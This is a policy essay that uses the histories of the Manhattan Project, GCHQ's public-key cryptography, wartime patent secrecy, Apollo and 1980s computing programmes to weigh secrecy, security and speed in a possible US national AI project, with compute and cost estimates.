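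The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway put the gain at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The American monopoly lasted about four years, and on Holloway's estimate it would have lasted five or six without espionage.

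Spying did not save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapon design, recalled that about 100 tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved around a year, which is close to the lower estimate for all the spying. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the programme, also kept the stolen papers from most of his scientists, so they had to work out many of the results again. The US government also helped the Soviet programme by publishing an official history in August 1945, the Smyth Report, which described which ways of making bomb material had worked.

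### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in the open

A secret can also lose its value when somebody else independently makes the same discovery. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, showed in an internal paper that this was unnecessary in principle. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method.

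In Cocks's method, the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, *n*. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. Recovering the message requires the two primes, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them when *n* is hundreds of digits long. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a second method, which lets two people agree on a key over an open line.

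GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the idea but made little use of it, partly because computers were too slow. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published Williamson's method in 1976, without knowing of his work, and added the idea of a digital signature, which proves who sent a message. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a more general form of Cocks's method, now known as RSA after their initials. They founded a company to sell it, and in the 1990s web browsers used it to protect card payments. GCHQ disclosed its own discoveries in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

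GCHQ was less than four years ahead of the public invention of RSA, and it kept its own work secret for another twenty. Publishing in 1973 might not have brought online shopping any sooner, because the web did not yet exist. But open publication of RSA let mathematicians around the world spend decades trying to break it, and banks could trust it because they had seen those attempts fail.

### The patents that the government locked away

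Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured the harm from secrecy across thousands of inventions, which shows its usual extent in a way that one famous discovery cannot. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25. An order suspended the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, under threat of prison. Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the fields most affected. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

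Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in wartime archives and matched them to records of almost 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He grouped inventions by how long they had stayed secret, which could be up to five years for an application from 1940 but only months for one from early 1945. He then compared each group with public patents of the same type and year. Simply comparing secret and public patents would have been misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more often than average.

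The effect of secrecy depended on who owned the invention. Among firms without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Among the agency's contractors, Gross detected no effect. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, and they had a customer for the invention. Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, so the secrecy orders seem to have delayed later inventors' use of the ideas but not prevented it permanently.

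Small firms without such contracts suffered most. The larger the share of a firm's applications that the government had made secret, the less likely the firm was to patent in the same field again, and this lasted until at least 1960. Some may have kept inventing and hidden the results as trade secrets, which would not appear in patent records. Secrecy also reduced sales. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from public patents appeared in the catalogues of DuPont, the largest US chemical company, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of those from secret patents did.

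The secrecy orders also kept information from spreading. New technical words from secret patents were no more common in books or other patents than words from public ones until 1945, when their use jumped. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer, so his results describe a temporary policy in a working market economy. For AI, they suggest that a closed programme could keep its own contractors productive. The start-ups and university groups left outside would lose out, and a delay of three or four years would do them more harm in AI than it did in synthetic rubber.

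### The cryptography request of December 2026

The NSA has tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after he protested in public. In 1981 a study group proposed that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did for a time.

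AI has brought the problem back. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, in talks that began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), *The New York Times* cited unnamed sources on 3 December in reporting that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing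 AI* (Barrett, 2026).

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The statement did not mention a pause. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those methods by mid-2027.

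Anthropic has published other attacks in full. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards, which would need a far larger quantum computer than anyone has. It has published attacks that criminals cannot yet use and withheld weaknesses in systems that people rely on now. Software companies have long treated security flaws similarly, though they usually publish the details once customers have had time to install a fix.

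The withheld findings caused confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described online rumours that banks were days or weeks from exposure. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, could not give details of a briefing he had received but told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, could be at risk. Faisal relayed a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the findings said the findings did not compromise the standard form of RSA, but a bank's security chief had no way to check either this claim or Prince's warning.

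Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, welcomed care over disclosure but opposed slowing research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would leave rivals free to find the same weakness. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the GCHQ case supports her argument, since outsiders found Cocks's method within four years without any leak. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, said this is a good time to find out which new encryption methods are weak because the internet is already replacing its old ones.

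The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. It makes sense if the companies are well ahead of every rival and cannot protect what they find. If rivals are close behind, a pause mainly delays the warning to defenders. That warning is urgent because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a method.

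Some testing of AI models is now secret too. According to a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), an executive order required agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the NSA's director decide when developers and researchers may see the results. The senator's office argued that open findings help the whole field. Secrecy is easier to justify for a test that also serves as a list of working attacks than for a model's overall score.

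### Guarding model weights and methods

The Soviet Union still needed years to build a bomb after stealing the design, but someone who steals a model's weights can use them almost at once. According to RAND (2024), the thief needs only two other things, the compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. For the study, researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five levels of protection.

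| Security level | Attackers the defences should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. A leading model takes up terabytes, and few employees need to read the raw numbers. A company can therefore keep the weights on isolated machines that return only the model's answers, and limit how much data can leave. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy one terabyte.

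Research methods are much harder to guard. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They identified 44 ways to steal a method, and the experts they consulted rated human spying and careless talk as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation. The lowest two of the five security levels need little beyond good office practice, and the third adds formal classification and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The top two require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel and remote work, which would end much of the informal exchange that researchers depend on.

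The leading companies appear to be around level 2 or 3, though outsiders can judge only from what the companies disclose. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most of them at those levels and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. When Anthropic strengthened its defences in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers but did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. The companies' December statement mentions tighter security but gives no level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 requirements for buildings, hardware and staff, aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

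State help may be necessary for the top levels of security. A company can buy locks and isolated computers, but it cannot search intelligence files on a job applicant or learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers. Its commercial reason to pay for security is also weak, since the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that some measures might be impossible without government support.

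The state can help with security without commanding the programme. Defence contractors have worked under state vetting and inspection for decades while keeping their own managers, and a civilian-led programme could accept the same arrangement. The state's own security record is also not reassuring. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, and in 2017 North Korean state hackers used a stolen NSA hacking tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

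### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy trade off. Its numbers are invented, except for the rate at which methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a method that cuts compute by nearly two-thirds saves as much as a year of ordinary progress.

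Suppose a US laboratory finds such a method and a rival would need 12 months to find it alone. The laboratory can publish it or keep it secret for a year. One hundred people know it, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. If a leak comes at once and destroys the whole lead, secrecy preserves an average of 12 × 0.61, or 7.3 months. Publishing preserves none of the lead, but it lets outsiders improve the method, which brings US progress forward by four months. In the starting case, the rival cannot use those improvements.

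| Assumption | Chance of a leak | Months of lead kept | Months lost relative to the rival | Balance for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 39% | 7.3 | 4 | +3.3 |
| 240 people know the method | 70% | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |
| The rival would find it in 4 months | 39% | 2.4 | 4 | −1.6 |
| The rival gains equally from outsiders' work | 39% | 7.3 | 0 | +7.3 |

Secrecy stops being worthwhile once about 220 people know the method. Compartmentalisation can keep the number lower, but it slows the laboratory's own staff, which the table does not account for. Secrecy also fails if the rival is close to making the same discovery. Not knowing that the rival had caught up, the laboratory would probably keep the secret all year anyway, just as GCHQ stayed silent long after 1977.

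The last row is probably the most realistic about publication, since a foreign rival can read a journal too. It strongly favours secrecy, but only if the lead is what matters. Secrecy would still delay the next improvements by four months for everyone, including the United States. Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a few months could decide a war would accept that delay. For Chessen and Martell, who care more about how widely a country uses AI, the delay could easily matter more than the lead. The case for secrecy therefore depends most on how much a month of lead is worth compared with a month of progress, and the history of espionage and patents cannot settle that.

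Guarding model weights harms outsiders much less than hiding the methods does, because millions of people can use a model over the internet without copying it. It mainly hurts researchers who need the weights to study how a model works, and a company could let some of them do so on its own machines.

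## Which model is faster

Secrecy protects a lead only once a programme has one. If defence control also made programmes faster, that would be a strong argument for the security-only model. The dates of the two famous programmes seem at first to suggest that it does.

### Three years for the bomb, eight for the Moon

Roosevelt tentatively approved an atomic bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval to build it that December, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service. The Army tested a bomb in July 1945, 42 months after the tentative approval and about 31 months after the final one. In May 1961, Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing, which NASA achieved 98 months later.

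The tasks were very different, however. The Army needed a device that would explode, whereas NASA had to keep three people alive for eight days and bring them home. Both programmes also built on earlier work. Physicists had been studying a bomb for the government since 1939, and engineers were developing the main engine of Apollo's rocket in the late 1950s. NASA met its public deadline with five months to spare. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it tested its bomb two months after the surrender of Germany, the enemy its founders had feared.

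Neither NASA nor the Pentagon stayed fast. In 2010 Congress told NASA to have a new heavy rocket ready by the end of 2016, and the rocket first flew in November 2022. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Something other than the choice between military and civilian control must therefore explain most of the speed of the 1940s and 1960s programmes.

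### What made them fast

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and it was easy to tell whether they had reached it. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with US energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, which cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the bomb. But Congress wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean at once, and the results had to sell in a market. The government was the customer for the bomb and the spacecraft, so neither had to make a profit.

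The science was also ready. By 1941 British physicists had calculated that an atomic bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry was feasible, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. Apollo needed a great deal of new engineering but no new physics. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argues that a successful moonshot needs a clear method as well as a clear goal. As an example of a project that had only the goal, it cites Europe's Human Brain Project, which spent ten years and €1 billion trying to simulate a human brain. Critics said from the start that the necessary technology did not exist, and the project ended in 2023 without achieving the simulation.

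Money mattered mainly because it let managers absorb expensive mistakes. Early planners expected the bomb to cost about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the Army had spent some $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. Secrecy helped Groves, since congressional leaders approved funds in early 1944 without knowing what the money was for. NASA had to request its money in public, but Webb roughly doubled his engineers' cost estimate before taking it to Congress, which gave the agency room for setbacks.

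The Army spent much of its money trying several methods at once. It built three kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge as well as the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs. In the simpler one, a gun fired one piece of bomb material into another. In July 1944 the laboratory concluded that this would not work with plutonium from Hanford, which gave off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start before the pieces met. A small group had been working since 1943 on the second design, which squeezed a ball of plutonium with explosives. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around that method, and it worked a year later. Without it, the Hanford plutonium could not have been used in a bomb, and Oak Ridge had made only enough uranium for one bomb by August 1945.

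Apollo saved time differently, by settling on one route to the Moon and then testing the whole rocket at once. NASA compared several routes for more than a year before deciding, in July 1962, that a small lander would leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. In late 1963 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, ordered engineers to fly the complete Saturn V from its first test instead of adding one working stage at a time. The third Saturn V to fly carried three astronauts around the Moon. Mueller took this method from the Air Force's missile programmes, so a civilian agency could use military expertise without being run by the military.

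None of these causes required defence control. Neither did priority over other customers, since Kennedy gave Apollo the highest rating under the Defense Production Act. The Army's main additional advantage was its freedom to override people. It moved about 3,000 residents off the Oak Ridge site without a public hearing, some with a few weeks' notice. That freedom came largely from the war. In peacetime, environmental law, property law and budget rules also bind the Pentagon, with some exemptions.

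### Two programmes that missed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they worked, so almost any feature they shared can look like a cause of success. Two 1980s programmes that tried to make computers reason, one civilian and one run by the Pentagon, are a useful check.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) put its cost over ten years at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and its workforce at around 100 young engineers. The engineers set out to build computers that drew logical conclusions from stored knowledge, with many processors working in parallel. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) recalled that Japan also hoped to gain prestige and answer the accusation that it only exploited other countries' ideas.

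The engineers built working parallel machines, but few people outside the project wanted them. The project had committed to specialised hardware and to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. During those ten years, ordinary processors became much faster and cheaper, and most programmers kept using other languages. At the end, the ministry offered the project's software for free.

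Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call the project a total failure because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". He thought that standard was wrong for basic research and praised the gains from parallel computing. His praise deserves somewhat less weight because he worked in the same field, and Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as a parade of logic-programming researchers urging two ministry officials to extend the project. Training was a more durable benefit. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) credited the project with teaching advanced computer science to hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

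The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it, and universities and companies did the work. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the cost at just over $1 billion by 1993. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to its records. The initiative aimed for machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and think. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy.

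The Navy got useful software, and speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. By late 1989 one system recognised a thousand-word vocabulary with 94 per cent accuracy. The military used another of the programme's planning tools in 1990 to move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. But DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The biggest disappointments were computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly redirected the effort towards faster computers, and Congress never asked it to account for the original goal.

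Roland and Shiman blame some of this on management. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to follow the research wherever it led, while his director, Robert Cooper, wanted military products that he could sell to Congress. Successive managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted it further. The deeper reason is that DARPA had to invent its components and could not schedule when that would happen. Apollo's components were already within reach, so NASA could rescue a late one with more money and people.

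The computers of the time support this view. Strategic Computing aimed for machines that ran ten billion instructions a second. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, can perform about 2.2 × 10^21 simple operations a second, according to *Colossus 2*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI. That is roughly 200 billion times as many, though the operations are not identical. Gwern likewise concluded in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, that it was too early for many of the programme's goals. No plausible budget would have bought the chips of the 2020s in 1985, although a supporter of crash programmes could argue that DARPA's $100 million a year, a tiny share of the US economy, was never enough.

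The two failures are therefore poor evidence against either kind of leadership. Strategic Computing is also a test of defence direction without much secrecy, because many of its researchers worked openly at universities.

The prospects of an AI programme today depend on which goal the government chooses. A much larger training run resembles Apollo, in that engineers broadly know how to do it. AGI is a less definite goal, because people disagree about what would count and nobody can be sure that more compute is enough. A government that promised AGI by a fixed date would therefore take a risk that Kennedy's engineers did not face. AGI is still a far better prospect now than machine intelligence was in 1983, when researchers had neither the compute nor the methods.

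### How large a training run could the government buy?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that a US national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assumed strong political support and did not predict that such a project would happen.

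One of their two calculations starts from a budget. At its peak, all of NASA took about 0.8 per cent of GDP, which they put at $244 billion a year in 2025. They supposed that the government spends this much for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year. The rest is multiplication:

1. Hardware, measured at first-year prices: 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion.
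2. Peak speed, at 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar: about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second.
3. Useful speed, after doubling for less precise 8-bit arithmetic and assuming that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak: about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second.
4. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds: about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Their other calculation counts the AI chips that the United States would probably have anyway. They projected the growth in Nvidia's sales forward and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of these would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If we assume 8-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent efficiency, as in the budget calculation, the result is closer to 1.8 × 10^29. Both figures are near their headline figure.

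The largest known training run by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Companies no longer publish such figures for most new models, and some outside estimates for the largest 2026 models are around 10^27. The projected national run would be 200 to 400 times larger than these. The table shows how far single data centres fall short of that run, assuming the same efficiency and 100-day limit.

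| Chips available to the run | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Fraction of 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, since mid-2026 | 1.1 million | 7.6 × 10^27 | About 1/26 |
| Largest site that Epoch AI projects for November 2027 | 3.5 million | 2.4 × 10^28 | About 1/8 |
| National pool in the estimate | 27 million | 1.8 × 10^29 | About 9/10 |

Enough chips for such a pool will probably exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by early January 2026. By Epoch AI's count, yearly additions have since been growing about 2.5-fold. But the chips belong to many owners, are spread across hundreds of buildings and already have customers. Berg and Ho pointed out that a war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply.

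Power is a bigger problem than first estimated. The original estimate was that the national pool of 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, a little more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Gas-fired plants due in 2027 were expected to be able to supply it. Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts for 1.1 million equivalents. At that rate the pool would need about 23 gigawatts, or 16 if chips became 40 per cent more efficient in the meantime. The low estimate appears to come from assuming that chips achieving 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic draw only 40 per cent of their peak power. Chips also use energy to move data and wait for one another, so their consumption does not fall nearly that far.

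The largest site in November 2026 had about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A national training run by the end of 2027 would therefore have to link many sites, which is technically harder than training in one place. Berg and Ho also warned that engineers need time for smaller trial runs before a huge one, and more money does little to shorten this process. Their three years of spending would have had to start in 2025, and no such project has begun.

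A larger training run also does not necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI noted that it probably used more in total once experiments are included. A project that put all its chips into one record-breaking run would leave its researchers none for experiments.

### Companies already spend more than Apollo did

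Each historical programme took 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Chessen and Martell use this figure. The figures Berg and Ho used imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. Another year's growth and inflation would bring it to roughly $32 trillion, so 0.4 per cent is now about $128 billion.

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion on capital projects, mostly for AI and partly outside the United States. As a share of the economy, that is about five times the peak yearly spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking, which reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the AI boom. The increase alone is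 more than $200 billion a year. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Companies are also building at something like wartime speed. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the site had about 278,000 H100 equivalents running that October and 1.1 million by June 2026. During the Second World War, the Army took about a year to build the first large reactor at Hanford. A new government programme would have much less to add than NASA or the Manhattan Project did, because neither of them had competitors spending several times their budget on the same goal.

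### What a government could still add

Pooling chips offers the quickest gain. Berg and Ho estimated that merging US companies' chips would give one project four or five times the compute of the largest existing project. The compute used for leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so pooling would bring the next stage forward by about 10 to 12 months. This would work only once, because the project would then have to wait for new chips again. The government has few chips of its own to contribute. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* puts the private share of AI supercomputer capacity at 80 per cent in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

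Pooling also risks leaving no alternative if the chosen method fails. The Manhattan Project survived the failure of its plutonium gun because another group was already working on an alternative. Today several companies try different methods at their own expense, and a single project built around one record-breaking run could easily end that. Chessen and Martell wanted public money for approaches that companies neglect, partly in case China succeeds with a different method. Such funding suits a broad civilian programme, but it speeds progress only if the favoured method stalls.

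Electricity and permits are probably the more valuable contribution. According to Cleanview, a data firm, Musk's company built its first Memphis site in four months by using mobile gas generators instead of waiting years for a grid connection. For Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, Epoch AI suggests. These arrangements have drawn lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. A government could offer federal land, a single permit and priority orders for turbines and transformers. The Department of Energy could do all of this just as well as the Pentagon, since the Defense Production Act already covers energy supplies.

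Long-term government funding might matter if investors lose confidence. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would mean more borrowing. In a later study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to hold back the growth of compute in the near term. The government could promise to buy computing capacity years ahead, much as it promised to buy vaccines in 2020, to keep construction going through a downturn. But public money is not always steadier. NASA's budget peaked three years before the Moon landing, and Strategic Computing lost funds within four years of its start.

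### What security would take away

A security-only project would have to wait for clearances and approvals before starting work. In 2025 a typical investigation for a Top Secret clearance took about eight months, and many AI researchers could not get one because they are not citizens. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. Inspectors must also approve buildings and networks before anyone uses them for classified work. A company that already runs a large data centre would have to rebuild parts of it or move its most sensitive work.

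Ordinary defence procurement is slower still. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that major weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. That average overstates the likely delay for an AI project, because the Pentagon can use flexible agreements that skip most procurement rules, and it has signed up AI companies within months. An urgent project would certainly be allowed to use these agreements.

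These delays would partly overlap, and people could work on unclassified tasks while they waited. Even so, a year of vetting and rebuilding would cancel out roughly the time gained by pooling chips. A civilian-led programme could pool the same chips with fewer clearances, but with a greater risk of theft. It would face similar delays if it adopted the strictest security for the model weights.

Groves avoided some of the wait for security clearances by letting people start work before they were cleared, as he did with Oppenheimer, but today's clearance rules would not give a project director the same discretion.

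## Benefits outside the programme, civilian and military

Chessen and Martell preferred Apollo to the Manhattan Project partly because they thought Apollo's benefits had spread widely. They credited it with new products, the beginnings of a commercial launch industry, and scholarships, one of which helped Martell's mother earn a mathematics degree in 1962. Economists call such benefits spillovers, because they reach people and firms that did not pay for the research. The Manhattan Project had spillovers too, including nuclear power, so the two models differ in the size and timing of their spillovers.

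### How results get out

Results leave a programme by four main routes. A fifth route runs in the opposite direction, with the military buying technology that civilian customers have already paid for.

| Route | How outsiders gain | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | They read about a method and build on it | Stops it until the government releases the information |
| Trained people | Engineers take their skills to the next job | Slows it, since they can take general skills but not classified details |
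| Early purchases | Government orders pay for the factories and experience that later make a product cheap | Little, if the maker may sell similar products to others |
| Shared infrastructure | They use a network or satellite system that the state paid for | Stops it until the state opens the system, though the design can stay secret |
| Military purchase of civilian products | The armed forces get improvements that other customers paid for | Can cut the supply, if it closes the companies to other customers |

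Gross's study of wartime patents, which found that secrecy set later inventors back by a few years, was mostly about publication. The integrated circuit, GPS and the internet involved the other routes, and the Pentagon paid a large part of the early costs of all three.

### Chips for missiles and for the Moon

Companies invented the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an early version with hand-attached gold wires, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to connect the parts without them. That year Eldon Hall, who designed missile guidance computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded the Navy to buy 64 of Kilby's circuits at $1,000 each. They arrived in 1962, too late for his missile. By then Fairchild was selling its own chip on the open market, and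 when Hall's team ordered 100 at $43.50 each, they arrived within days. NASA agreed to let him build the Apollo guidance computer from these chips.

The Apollo guidance computer took 60 per cent of all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963, according to *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019). Fairchild could not keep up with demand because most of its chips did not work. Then Ed Porter, a technician still studying for his engineering degree, suggested a new way of growing the silicon layers, and the share of working chips rose more than 25-fold. Fairchild supplied most of the nearly 200,000 chips for the first version of the computer at $20 to $30 each. At that price, the chips cost about $4 million to $6 million in total, or about 0.02 per cent of Apollo's $25 billion.

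The Air Force did much the same for a nuclear missile. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II, and by 1965 the missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer of chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The government spent little on the research itself. By 1964 an initial $2 million of public money had led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies that wanted the orders.

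High prices did more than secrecy to keep chips from civilian buyers. Military and space customers bought nearly every chip sold in 1963, and some in the industry expected them to still be buying about half in 1970, but civilian demand grew faster than that. The economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry puts the average price of a chip at $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968, by which time the military share of sales had fallen to 37 per cent. The computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips for one series of business machines. The leading chipmakers then lost interest in Apollo's small, demanding orders, and Philco-Ford, an early transistor maker that wanted to return to the business, made most of the 800,000 chips for the later version of Apollo's computer.

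Apollo was a public Moon programme and Minuteman a nuclear weapon, but this made little difference to the benefits outside the programmes. The Air Force could keep Minuteman's guidance secret without stopping Texas Instruments from using what it had learned to make chips for other customers. Apollo did have one advantage for outsiders, because Hall chose a standard part that anyone could order, whereas Minuteman's circuits were custom designs.

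### GPS, from military system to open service

The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System in 1973 to guide ships, aircraft and weapons. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver multiplies the signal's delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites, three to find its position in three dimensions and a fourth to correct the small error in its cheap clock. The designers gave the system an encrypted signal for the military and a less precise one that anyone could use.

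In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. President Ronald Reagan responded by promising the world free use of GPS once it was ready. GPS's design already included an open signal, so the promise mainly gave manufacturers a reason to trust that the signal would stay open. Popular accounts often treat the promise as the moment GPS became civilian.

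The civilian GPS signal stayed open, but from 1990 the Pentagon added errors to it, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that an enemy could not use the signal to aim weapons. Civilian receivers were then accurate to about 100 metres, which was good enough for a ship in mid-ocean but not for working out which street a driver was on.

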